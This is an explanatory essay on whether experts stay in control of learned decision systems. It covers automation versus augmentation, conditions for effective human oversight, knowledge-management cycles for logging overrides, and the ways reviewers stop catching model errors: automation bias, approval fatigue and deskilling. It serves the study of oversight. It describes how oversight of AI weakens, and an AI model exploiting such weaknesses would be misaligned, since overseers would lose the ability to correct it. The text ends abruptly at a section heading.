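# Automating decisions or augmenting experts: can knowledge management keep people in control of learned decision systems?

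## What it means to automate a decision or to augment an expert

Many organisations now use statistical models to judge individual cases. Banks score loan applicants, courts receive risk scores for defendants, and universities rank applications. A learned decision system is a model of this kind whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Its output either decides a case or recommends a decision. Some newer systems use language models, but the question of who should decide is much older than they are.

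An organisation that adopts a learned decision system has to divide the work between the model and its staff. Under automation, the model's output takes effect without an expert judging the case. Under augmentation, an expert decides the case with the model's help. Both terms describe only who does what, so whether the expert decides better with the model has to be measured.

Many organisations choose augmentation because they want a person in control. To make that control real, they use knowledge management, the organised practice of eliciting, recording, sharing and revising what an organisation's members know. They write down the model's assumptions, log when experts disagree with it, and try to capture what the experts know. Whether this works depends partly on what "control" means, which the usual vocabulary does little to clarify.

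### One radiologist, four arrangements

A hospital radiologist might read chest scans alongside a model that scores each scan for suspected cancer and draws a box around the area that raised the score. Each case ends with a letter either calling the patient back for further tests or giving the all clear.

The hospital could automate the decision. The system would send a recall letter to patients whose model score is above a threshold and an all-clear to those below it, without a radiologist opening the scan. People would still have chosen the threshold, but nobody would judge each patient's case.

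The model could also decide unless the radiologist objects. The letters wait in a queue until six in the evening and then go out unless she has stopped them. If she looks at a scan properly and lets the letter go, she has judged the case. If she is too busy to look at it, the letter still goes out, and the decision for that patient is automated.

In the third arrangement, the radiologist decides after seeing the model's output. No letter leaves the hospital until she signs it. This is augmentation, and it is what most people picture when a hospital promises that a doctor makes the final decision.

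Finally, the model could decide the clear cases and pass the rest to her. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this, called conformal prediction. The model produces a set of possible answers, built to contain the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set holds one answer, that answer takes effect, and if it holds more than one, a person chooses.

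That guarantee is weaker for a patient whose scan no one reads. Suppose the hospital sets the probability at 95%. With only two possible answers, a set that contains both cannot be wrong, so every error falls among the scans that the radiologist never sees (ignoring empty sets). If the model passes 40% of scans to her, the permitted errors, 5% of all scans, could all be in the remaining 60%. The error rate among the scans she never sees could therefore be as high as 5/60, or about 8%.

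According to research that Sterz and colleagues cite, a person and a model together are more accurate on certain tasks when the person may choose only from the set of answers the model offers. This restriction changes nothing when there are only two possible answers, but with thirty possible diagnoses it would stop a radiologist from giving the right one whenever the model had left it out. Such a rule can therefore raise average accuracy and still prevent the expert from correcting a particular mistake.

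| Arrangement | If the radiologist does nothing | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | The letter goes out | Automation |
| The model decides unless she objects | The letter goes out | Automation for every scan she does not judge |
| She decides after seeing the output | No letter goes out | Augmentation |
| The model settles clear cases | Letters go out for clear cases only | Automation for clear cases, augmentation for the rest |

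Engineers have classified arrangements like these for decades. An early scale by Sheridan and Verplank had ten levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses four scales, one for each function a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the decision. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate different functions to different degrees.

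For the hospital, acquiring information means fetching the new scan and the patient's earlier ones. Analysis produces the score and the box, selection is the choice between recall and all-clear, and carrying out that choice means sending the letter. When the radiologist signs every letter, analysis may be almost entirely automatic, but she still makes the selection. When she can only object, all four functions run automatically, and she can only veto the last. Automation and augmentation differ in who selects the decision, not in how much of the work the machine does.

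Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it, and that it can create new demands for coordination. A radiologist who used to search the whole image may, with the model, mostly judge the boxes it marks, which is a different task and might require different skills. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore judge a design first by its effect on human performance, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

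In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that levels-of-automation models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions do not match real-life observations. The levels remain useful for describing what a hospital intended, but they are a poor guide to what happens there when it is busy.

### Who is in whose loop

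People outside engineering usually discuss this in terms of a "human in the loop". In the debate over autonomous weapons, the phrase has a fairly precise meaning. A human in the loop must start the action, while a human on the loop watches and may abort it. If the human is out of the loop, the weapon acts with no one involved. By these definitions, the radiologist who signs each letter is in the loop, the one who can stop letters before six o'clock is on it, and the one who never sees the scan is out of it.

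In computing, the phrase has taken on a much broader meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. The paper traces it to three sources that have since merged: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. The definition covers someone paid to label old images as fully as a doctor who signs a diagnosis.

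Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, want to separate these again. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the model controls the decision and people supply labels, corrections or advice. Active learning is a typical case: the system selects the examples whose predictions are least certain, a person labels them, and the next version of the model trains on those labels. Our radiologist could spend every Friday labelling two hundred difficult scans in this way without deciding any patient's case, and the hospital could still truthfully say that it has a human in the loop.

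Their other category, "AI-in-the-loop", covers systems in which the person is in control and the model assists. For example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and the system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She can change the prescription or reply that relieving acute pain matters more. They distinguish the two categories by asking whether the whole process would exist without the AI. Doctors prescribed drugs before such software existed, but a video recommender can't recommend anything without its model.

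They object to the label "human-in-the-loop" because several systems that carry it in fact leave the human in control. They argue that researchers then wrongly evaluate these systems by the model's accuracy alone, instead of asking what happened to the patient and how the person used the output.

The distinction Natarajan and colleagues draw is a good one, but some of their own examples are hard to classify. They put fraud detection under automation and describe it as AI flagging suspicious transactions and humans confirming them. If a person really judges each flagged transaction, that part is augmentation by the definitions above, while every transaction the model does not flag goes through unexamined. The system as a whole is the fourth arrangement, which neither label covers. They also put the early detection of Alzheimer's disease from patient data such as MRI scans under automation,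 and the choice of a treatment plan under collaboration. They say that the two kinds of problem are usually nested, so a well-defined subtask suits automation even though the whole diagnosis does not. This fits the hospital example well, since the model can find the suspicious area on its own and the radiologist can still be responsible for the decision.

Labels can also mislead in the other direction. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue that "decision support" is the wrong name for most medical tools sold under it because, in their view, the tools rarely support a doctor's reasoning. They give the doctor a finished conclusion that competes with her own judgement, and the only support is usually an explanation of that conclusion. The paper argues from the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction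 to infection that doctors struggle to recognise, and does not count how many tools work this way. But the argument also applies to radiology. A screen that shows "cancer: 87%" and a screen that brings up the patient's earlier scans at the same angle both leave the radiologist to sign the report, but only the first gives her an answer.

### What experts know, and what they can write down

If the signature does not guarantee control, the organisation needs something more, and knowledge management is meant to provide it. Its central difficulty is that, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. A radiologist, for example, may see within seconds that a shadow is an old scar but struggle to explain how she saw it. Explicit knowledge is what someone has put into words or numbers.

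*A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation* (Nonaka, 1994) uses this distinction to explain how organisations learn. Nonaka divides tacit knowledge into a technical part, the know-how of a craft, and a cognitive part, the mental model of the world through which a person perceives a problem. He describes four ways in which one kind of knowledge turns into another. The radiology examples used here to illustrate his theory are not from his paper.

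- Socialisation, from tacit to tacit: a trainee sits beside a senior radiologist for months and picks up where to look first.
- Externalisation, from tacit to explicit: the senior radiologist tries to say why that shadow looked like a scar, and writes it down.
- Combination, from explicit to explicit: the department merges her notes with published guidelines and the model's test results into one reading protocol.
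- Internalisation, from explicit to tacit: a new colleague reads several hundred scans by the protocol and eventually stops needing to look at it.

Nonaka's main claim is that an organisation learns when it manages all four as a continuing cycle. He drew this cycle as a spiral that widens from one person to a group and then to the whole organisation. He thought each step needs its own trigger. Socialisation starts when people form a team, and externalisation starts when they talk at length and use metaphors. Documentation and coordination between departments support combination, and internalisation comes from trying things out.

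He also described what happens when an organisation gets stuck on one step. Pure socialisation produces knowledge that rarely spreads beyond the people who learned it together. Pure combination can become a superficial rearrangement of existing records, with little connection to present reality. The second warning seems more relevant here, since it applies to a hospital that compiles override statistics every quarter but never discusses a single scan.

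Nonaka wanted to explain innovation, such as how firms develop new products, so using his theory to explain how staff keep a machine in check needs separate evidence. The theory has also been criticized. *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, a later article on the controversy, describes tacit and explicit knowledge as lying along a continuum, which suggests that the useful question is how much of a given skill an expert can write down.

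Nonaka did not have to account for learned models. In *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) point out that what a model has learned from data is also hard to put into words, and they call it tacit machine knowledge. (Chatterji is chief economist at OpenAI, though the company did not support the work.) Their main example is NotCo, a food company whose model designs plant-based copies of animal products. One early recipe for milk contained dill, because its properties looked useful in the data, and the milk came out green. Every chef knew that milk is not green, but this was so obvious that it had not been passed on to the model.

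NotCo responded by recording the judgements of its chefs and tasters and feeding them back into the model. A hospital can do the same with its radiologists' corrections. Colleagues can use these records to see where the model goes wrong, but the records also provide training data for a model that may reduce the need for those colleagues. Augmentation can gradually become automation this way without anyone deliberately choosing it.

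Four practices matter most for control. The organisation can document the model's assumptions, including its purpose, training data, test results and known limits. If the training scans all came from one make of scanner, that belongs in the document. The organisation can also record overrides, which are decisions that go against the model's recommendation, and the experts' reasons for them. An override can correct a mistake by the model or introduce a new one, so the number of overrides alone is not informative. Interviews or written rules can capture a senior radiologist's expertise before retirement. Finally, colleagues can review cases together, which is the only one of the four practices that leaves much room for knowledge nobody has written down.

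### What control requires

Each of these practices could work well in a hospital where the radiologist controls nothing. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, set out what a person needs to oversee a system effectively, a word they treat as interchangeable with "meaningfully". They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions that must all hold.

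The person needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For the radiologist, the power to disregard a score and send a different letter may be enough, even without access to the model's code. A "pseudo-option" does not count, such as a broken stop button or the chance to object in a workplace where people routinely ignore her objections. An unattractive option is still real, so if stopping a letter takes her ten minutes of forms, she has the power to stop it even though the forms give her a reason not to.

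The expert needs epistemic access, which means enough knowledge of the situation in which she is deciding. She needs to know what the model is doing, where the risks are, what she can do about them and what will follow if she does. Her knowledge need not be perfect. A radiologist can know enough without understanding how a neural network works, provided she can tell which scans the model tends to misread.

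She also needs self-control, which means being able to decide on any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine this. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A radiologist on the hundredth unremarkable scan of the day is in much the same position, and documentation won't keep her alert.

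Last, she needs fitting intentions, which means she has to want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. Malice would defeat this condition, but ordinary incentives are probably the more common problem. If the hospital pays her by the number of scans she clears, she has a reason to agree with the model. Record-keeping can also encourage agreement. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let an output stand that they would otherwise have changed, if they expect to have no good explanation for the change. The plan to log overrides with reasons may therefore discourage an expert's best-founded objections, since those may be the ones she cannot put into words.

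The conditions come from conceptual analysis, not an experiment. The group deliberately left words like "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different amounts of power and knowledge. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. Still, the first three conditions match what philosophers usually require for moral responsibility, which gives the list some outside support. For example, we would hesitate to blame a radiologist for a missed cancer if one of those conditions were not met.

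*Don't blame me (2026)*, an experiment on people who oversee a system with automated support, offers a little empirical backing. After a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had a choice. These are self-reports, so they do not show how much anybody knew or could have prevented. They do suggest that the conditions are linked in practice, and that taking away someone's options may also weaken their sense of understanding the situation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)* connects the same four conditions to job design. It argues that stimulating work and autonomy help people stay attentive, and that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, although designers cannot rule out people with bad ones.

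Knowledge management practices seem to support these four conditions unevenly. Documents about the model improve epistemic access, and in Sterz and colleagues' overview of what helps and hinders oversight, measures that make a system easier to understand contribute only to that condition. Training contributes to all four. Hospital rules grant the authority to stop a letter, and radiologists stay alert largely because of sensible staffing. A department could therefore document its model very well without improving the other three conditions.

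Meaningful control means that the expert has the information, ability, authority and motive to change a wrong decision, and does so often enough to matter. The four conditions alone are not enough, because a radiologist might seem to meet them all on paper and still let most of the model's errors through, which would leave patients little better protected than if they had no radiologist.

Advocates of knowledge management hold that good records and shared expertise can give experts what they need to catch a model's errors, so that augmentation leaves people in real control. Critics reply that human review still fails, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, and partly because long use of such systems weakens the skills that oversight requires, as Mitchell and colleagues argue about AI agents. Others would let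 the model decide when it is more accurate than the expert, unless the two together do better than either alone, which is called synergy.

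## The case that knowledge management keeps experts in control

People who favour knowledge management think an expert can lose control of a learned decision system in two ways. She may be unable to see what the model assumes, so she has no good basis for disagreeing with it. Or she may correct its decision for one patient, but the correction is then lost and the model later makes the same mistake.

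The company that built the model knows which scanners produced the training images, but the radiologist doesn't. She knows that the model confuses the ends of ribs with tumours, but nobody who could change the model hears about it. In both cases, somebody has knowledge that never reaches the person who needs it, so advocates conclude that an organisation can keep its experts in control by managing this knowledge better.

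Knowledge management has long involved moving expertise into machines. According to the review *Navigating the AI revolution*, the field relied on expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s and has since moved to conversational tools that let people and AI produce knowledge together. Staff could in principle read the rules in an expert system because people wrote them, but a learned model has no such list, so someone has to work out its assumptions and write them down.

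*Stop Calling It Automation*, an opinion article in the trade magazine KMWorld, argues that human review should be "as permanent as access control or version history," even as models improve, because a model can flag a pattern but cannot answer for a bad outcome. It also argues that success depends mostly on governance, meaning who decides what the system may retrieve, who reviews its output, who is accountable for its errors, and how fast the organisation can shut it down.

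The article offers no data, and its main argument is about accountability. Holding someone accountable is easier than giving them control, and a hospital can hold a radiologist responsible for a letter that she had no realistic chance of correcting. To show that she can correct it, advocates need the practical half of their case, a cycle in which knowledge passes from experts to the model and back.

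### Following one mistake through the cycle

The cycle begins before the hospital relies on its chest-scan model, when someone asks the senior radiologists what they look for. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, recorded much of this at a large American teaching hospital, where radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud to trainees. A lung nodule, a small growth that may be cancer, looks much like a blood vessel on a single image. The radiologists scroll through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan to see whether the shape continues, as a vessel would, or ends abruptly, as a nodule would. They also adjust the contrast and look for older scans. One radiologist stopped worrying about a three-millimetre nodule after finding it at the same size on a scan from five years earlier.

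An interviewer can write all of that down, but other judgements are harder to record. Another radiologist looked at a faint spot, thought it seemed almost like fat, decided it looked like a nodule after all, and wondered aloud whether she was going crazy.

Next, the hospital records the model's assumptions, perhaps in a short standard form called a model card. The most useful entries are the ones a radiologist can compare with how she works. Suppose the model is given only the current scan. A radiologist who knows this will give little weight to a high score for a small spot that hasn't changed in five years, because the score doesn't take the earlier scans into account. She needs both the interview notes and the model card to work this out.

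The information then has to reach her while she is reading the scan. A forty-page document in a shared folder won't help her with the sixty-third patient of the day. The hospital could instead display "earlier scans not used" beside the score, but only for patients who have earlier scans. If the message appeared on every case, she would probably stop reading it.

Suppose the model marks a spot near the chest wall that the radiologist recognises as the end of a rib. She overrides the mark and chooses "normal bone" from a short list of reasons. The list should include "I can't say why", so that she can still override a mark when she has no ready explanation. The software saves the image, the score and the model's version along with her decision. Months later, someone adds what happened to the patient, because without that nobody can tell whether the override corrected a mistake or introduced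 one.

After three months, the log might contain forty overrides with the reason "normal bone". The radiologists review them with someone who understands the model. In thirty-seven cases the follow-up scans show nothing, but in the other three there was a nodule against the rib. So the model marks too much bone, and the radiologists have become a little too quick to dismiss its marks there. The group should also review some scans on which everyone agreed with the model, because the log doesn't include model errors that the radiologists accepted.

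The group then has to decide what to change. If all forty marks scored between 50 and 60 out of 100, raising the threshold from 50 to 60 would remove the thirty-seven false ones, but also the three real nodules and any nodules elsewhere in the lungs that scored in that range. The group might therefore keep the threshold and instruct radiologists to scroll through the neighbouring slices before dismissing any mark that touches a rib. It can also send the forty images to the company that built the model, though that correction may take much longer. Lebovitz and colleagues explain that in the United States, a clinical model can't keep learning once regulators have approved it, and the vendor has to seek further approval for an updated version.

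Finally, the hospital tells the radiologists what changed. Skipping this step is easy but can be dangerous. A radiologist who has correctly learned to distrust the model near the ribs will keep distrusting it after an update fixes the problem, unless somebody tells her. Being told also lets her see whether the reasons she typed in led to anything, which probably affects how carefully she writes the next one.

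The cycle informs the radiologist and gives her some power over the system as well as the single letter in front of her, because the group review can lead to changes in the system. But every step takes time, and the cycle does not free up any.

### Knowledge that moves into and out of machines

Advocates can use Nonaka's theory to explain why a cycle like this should work, but all four of its conversions take place between people. Chatterji and colleagues add five movements that involve a machine, and illustrate them with NotCo, the food company whose model added dill to the milk and turned it green.

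They call the first one encoding, in which an organisation gives a model its written material to learn from. NotCo's system, called Giuseppe, received ingredient specifications, chemical measurements and earlier recipes. The green milk shows the limits of encoding, which covers only what somebody has written down. The chefs had always known what colour milk should be, but they didn't notice they were relying on that knowledge until they saw the green milk.

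Embedding uses people's choices, ratings and corrections to pass on some of what they can't fully write down. NotCo did this by feeding its chefs' and tasters' judgements back into Giuseppe. By 2021, more than twenty chefs and food scientists were testing over a hundred recipes a month.

Knowledge also moves in the other direction through extraction, which turns part of what a model has learned into output that people can examine. Output from a model called Giuseppe helped lead the team to combine pineapple and cabbage to imitate milk. Nobody had to understand how the model arrived at the combination, because a chef could make the recipe and taste it. The product reached Whole Foods stores across the United States in 2020.

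Assimilation happens more slowly, as people who work with a model for long enough start to absorb what it has learned, even if nobody puts it into words. A chef who keeps refining combinations she would never have tried on her own begins to notice and expect different things.

The last movement, machine transfer, involves no people. Developers can copy a trained model, or build another system from it, without first explaining what it has learned. NotCo now offers Giuseppe to other companies, and in 2025 it announced a partnership with the chocolate maker Barry Callebaut to develop recipes.

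All five have counterparts in the hospital. The model's developers encode guidelines and old reports, and radiologists embed their judgement whenever the hospital uses their overrides as training data. The box on the scan is a kind of extraction. A radiologist may learn through assimilation to notice faint nodules she used to miss, but she could just as easily pick up the model's mistakes. Lebovitz and colleagues similarly warn that professionals who routinely change their judgement to match a model may reproduce its errors.

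Machine transfer is probably the most worrying of the five for control. If the hospital passes its corrected model to a clinic in another town, the clinic gets the benefit of the overrides but none of the discussions behind them. Its radiologists may use a different scanner and not know why the model behaves as it does near the ribs. Chatterji and colleagues anticipate this problem. They argue that a model arrives without the new organisation's context or ideals, and that what it has learned becomes organisational knowledge only after people there have worked through it in a shared setting. On this view, the clinic would need its own cycle rather than inheriting the hospital's.

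They also borrow Nonaka's defence of redundancy, the deliberate overlap of people's work. When chefs, food scientists and tasters all examine the same prototype, the overlap gives them common ground, and disagreements force them to reconsider what they take for granted, even though the arrangement looks wasteful. The same reasoning supports the hospital's group review, which a manager counting scans per hour might otherwise cut first.

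The cycle would be harder to run in medicine than at NotCo, however. Anybody in the kitchen could see that the milk was green, but a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a mark may not find out for years, or ever, so her corrections can teach the model her mistakes. The essay is also conceptual. It relies largely on press reports and patents and includes no measurements, so we can't infer from NotCo's commercial success how often the chefs caught errors that mattered. Chatterji's post at OpenAI, which sells models to organisations, is another reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

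### What happens when experts can change the system

Some organisations have already given their experts a part in correcting the model. *Augmenting the algorithm* (Grønsund and Aanestad, 2020) followed an organisation in the international maritime trade for two years as it introduced an algorithm for data analysis and prediction. The organisation needed new roles and redistributed its existing expertise, so the algorithm did not simply replace people's work. Some of the new work was auditing, in which people established the correct answers themselves and compared the algorithm's output with them. They also altered the algorithm and the way the organisation collected its data.

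This resembles the hospital's cycle quite closely, and it shows that an organisation can make correcting a model part of people's jobs. The arrangement also changed several times over the two years, so a hospital should expect to keep revising its review process. But the work was meant to make the algorithm more accurate. That is valuable because it leaves fewer errors for the experts to find, though they may be no better at finding the ones that remain.

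Another project built a system around its experts' knowledge from the start. A scientific research centre had trouble combining what its specialists knew from experience with what they had written down. Over four years, researchers designed and introduced an AI system to connect the two, and the centre used it to study how prehistoric people lived in a cave in southern France. The work produced the knowledge augmentation model, a theory that extends Nonaka's four conversions. In it, experts' intuition and subject knowledge go into the AI in a form that can be explained, and the organisation's knowledge grows as the process repeats.

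The researchers used action research, which means they helped to change the organisation they were studying and revised their ideas as they went. This method is good for finding out what it takes to get such a system working. It is much less suited to showing that the system caused an improvement, since four years of attention from researchers might help a centre whatever software they install. The outcome they were interested in was also organisational knowledge, which is different from whether a specialist can stop a wrong decision. That question hardly comes up in the study of a prehistoric cave.

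The clearest numbers come from software operations. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe a trial with a team of eight engineers who took turns responding to faults in an online data service. Engineers like these work from runbooks, documents that list the steps for diagnosing and fixing a known problem. (D'Antonio and Xie both work at Amazon Web Services.)

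In the first phase, which lasted eight weeks, an AI agent read every new ticket, looked up the relevant runbook, searched the system's logs and posted a diagnosis with recommended actions. Its first comment typically appeared within 36 seconds. The engineer on duty still made the decisions. In the second phase, which lasted nine weeks, another agent compared the first agent's diagnosis of each resolved ticket with what the engineers had done, and suggested changes to the runbook wherever it found a gap. An engineer had to review each change before it was added to the runbook.

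This design addresses both of the advocates' complaints. The agent bases its advice largely on the same runbooks that the engineers read, so they can see much of what it relies on. When they correct a runbook, the agent uses the corrected version next time. Doing something similar with a model that scores chest scans is hard, because what it has learned isn't stored in a document that a radiologist can edit.

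Human review caught some mistakes. In one case, the agent proposed that a runbook send engineers to a log file that their service did not have, and the reviewer rejected the suggestion. In another, an internal software library caused a fault that no runbook covered. The agent found a loosely related runbook that was of little use, and the engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote a new runbook. D'Antonio and Xie also recommend keeping an agent from reading its own feedback directly, because it can otherwise reinforce its own bad solutions.

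The measurements are less encouraging than the examples. If the second agent's suggestions had encouraged the engineers to improve their documentation, updates should have become more frequent in the second phase. The weekly figures show the opposite:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook updates | 28 | 21 |
| Updates per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |
| Average days to resolve an automatic alarm | 4.2 | 4.7 |

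(The paper's text mentions 28 updates over the whole study, but its weekly figures add up to 49. The rates and averages in the table follow from those weekly figures.)

The fall may have an innocent explanation, since the engineers could have filled the most obvious gaps in the first phase and a single fault can produce several tickets. Still, the study offers no evidence that automatic suggestions led to more updates. In its busiest week, the team dealt with 27 tickets and made two updates. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that an agent can't replace a policy that requires or rewards runbook updates.

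D'Antonio and Xie are more optimistic about speed, and report that engineers resolved tickets faster as the study went on. The average time to resolve alarms did fall in the later weeks of the first phase, from almost 13 days to less than one. In the second phase it went up and down without a clear trend, and reached almost nine days in the seventh week. The study had no comparison team and no figures from before the agent arrived. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that their metrics are inconclusive, though the engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it. They also did not count how often the agent's diagnosis was wrong or how often an engineer noticed, and both numbers are needed to judge control.

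### What happens when experts can only question the system

The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed were in a weaker position than the engineers because they could neither change nor read the models they worked with. Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months in three departments of the hospital, watched 40 radiologists and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion first and then looked at the output of an AI tool, which came without an explanation. In most of the cases observed, the output conflicted with the radiologist's initial opinion.

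| Department | Main evidence | The tool's output | Usual response to a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | CT scans with many slices | A circle around each suspected nodule | Examined the area again and often changed the diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Mammograms, sometimes with ultrasound | Shapes around suspected cancers | Glanced at the area and dismissed the output |
| Children's bone age | One x-ray of the hand | An age in years and months | Looked at the same x-ray again and rarely changed the diagnosis |

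Only the lung radiologists regularly used the tool's results. They related the results to their own knowledge through what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices. They zoomed in on the marked area, scrolled through the slices around it, changed the contrast and checked earlier scans. When the tool marked three places that one radiologist had not flagged, he examined each one, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another quickly recognised two marks as normal bone protruding from the chest wall. None of them knew why the tool had marked these places, but they had enough evidence of their own to decide whether the marks were right.

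The bone-age department had much less to work with. Its radiologists compared the child's x-ray with a textbook that shows one standard image for each year of age, and the tool then gave them an answer such as 11 years and 8 months. They couldn't tell how it arrived at something so precise. Two radiologists tried to work out whether it was using the wrist bones, because they would have disagreed with it if it was, but they gave up. It was technically possible to produce an image showing which areas of the x-ray had most influenced the result, but the hospital had not installed that feature. This is a clear example for advocates of knowledge management, because existing technology could have helped the radiologists with a specific question about the model.

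This doesn't show that the feature would have improved their diagnoses. Lebovitz and colleagues think explanations may make it easier for experts to engage with a tool but not make them willing to. Published research had already reported that all three tools performed well, yet this evidently wasn't enough to make the other two departments use the results. The departments also differed in several ways, including the images, the difficulty of the task and time pressure, so comparing them can suggest why one group examined the output more closely but can't isolate the cause.

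Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung department's approach "engaged augmentation". They argue that unengaged augmentation, where experts blindly accept or ignore a tool's output, is much closer to automation. This seems right for blind acceptance, but not for ignoring the output. A breast radiologist who dismisses the tool's marks and makes her own diagnosis is still in control of the decision, even if the hospital is wasting its money on the tool.

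Engagement can also make a decision worse. A lung radiologist who reconsiders her diagnosis may replace a correct judgement with the tool's mistake. The study can't show how often this happened, because Lebovitz and colleagues didn't measure diagnostic accuracy or patient outcomes. In the breast department, for example, one radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked. A colleague examined the new images and judged the area benign, which agreed with the tool. But without longer follow-up, nobody could be certain who was right.

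One of their suggestions bears on the plan to log overrides. They think requiring professionals to explain why they overrule a tool might motivate them to examine its output more carefully. Sterz and colleagues worry that a similar requirement would discourage people from overruling a system. Both could happen in the same department, with radiologists examining each mark more carefully but rejecting fewer than they should. Neither group tested its idea.

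The lung radiologists spent extra time on a case whenever the tool disagreed with them, because they thought it picked up nodules they might miss. The breast radiologists often had more than 100 patients a day and less than three minutes for each, and most of them had decided that the tool's marks weren't worth checking. Vendors tend to promise that these tools will improve efficiency. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that if managers believe this and shorten the time for each diagnosis, they will probably encourage experts to stop examining the output at all.

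## The case that human review fails however well it is documented

Critics of human review think that supervising a good system weakens the abilities that supervision requires. In their view, a radiologist with a good model card, a well-kept override log and a reasonable workload would still get worse at catching the model's mistakes, so a hospital that hired more radiologists could reduce rushed diagnoses but not prevent this decline.

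The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about the operators of automated industrial processes. Engineers automate a job because they expect a machine to do it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine's work. They also leave operators the tasks they didn't know how to automate, which may be the hardest. Operators get little practice at the ordinary work, so their skills fade, and they have to keep watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

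Suppose our radiologist signs a hundred letters a day. If the model is wrong on 10% of scans, she sees about ten errors a day and soon learns what they look like. If it is wrong on 1%, she sees about one a day, and at 0.1% she sees about one every two working weeks. At that rate she could sign every letter without opening the scan and still be right 99.9% of the time, so she would have little reason to suspect that she had stopped checking.

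The more accurate model still makes fewer mistakes overall, which is good for patients. Bainbridge's argument is about the few that remain, which the hospital expects the radiologist to catch. She also worried that automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. A radiologist who trains with the model from her first day might likewise lack experience of working without it.

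Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. The chest-scan model gives the radiologist one result per patient, but an agent's supervisor may have to follow its plans, choice of tools and intermediate results, all of which can appear faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer." They ran no experiment, and some of the evidence they cite is users' own accounts of losing concentration.

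They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine evaluates a document, while someone supervising an agent has to authorise actions and keep track of a whole plan as it unfolds. This reply is reasonable for agents but weaker for a model that scores one scan at a time.

### How reviewers stop catching errors

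The critics' case combines several problems that need different remedies. In automation bias, for example, the radiologist can see that the box is around the end of a rib but assumes the model has detected something she can't see.

Anchoring happens when the first answer a person sees sways their judgment. A doctor who reads "cancer: 87%" before opening a scan may look for signs of cancer and give less weight to everything else. A colleague's note could have the same effect as a machine's prediction.

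She can also lose situation awareness, her sense of what is happening around her and what it means. Suppose the hospital replaces a scanner and the new images are slightly darker. A radiologist who reads every scan closely will probably notice the change and wonder whether the model still works on the new images, but one who mostly checks boxes might not.

Approval fatigue sets in when people have to approve so many things that they stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues describe it among people who use agents, many of which repeatedly prompt them for permission to continue. The radiologist might develop it too after signing her eightieth all-clear of the day.

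Deskilling takes longer to develop than approval fatigue or anchoring, and is probably harder to reverse. A night's sleep might cure the fatigue and a redesigned screen might reduce the anchoring, but a radiologist who can no longer recognise a faint nodule without help would have to relearn how.

An experiment on mammograms suggests how large these effects can be. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

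| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment didn't use a real product, so its figures don't measure how often this happens in hospitals. It also can't separate automation bias from anchoring, because every suggestion was labelled as coming from an AI. A colleague's wrong opinion might have misled the radiologists just as badly.

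### Forty heart sounds and a failing model

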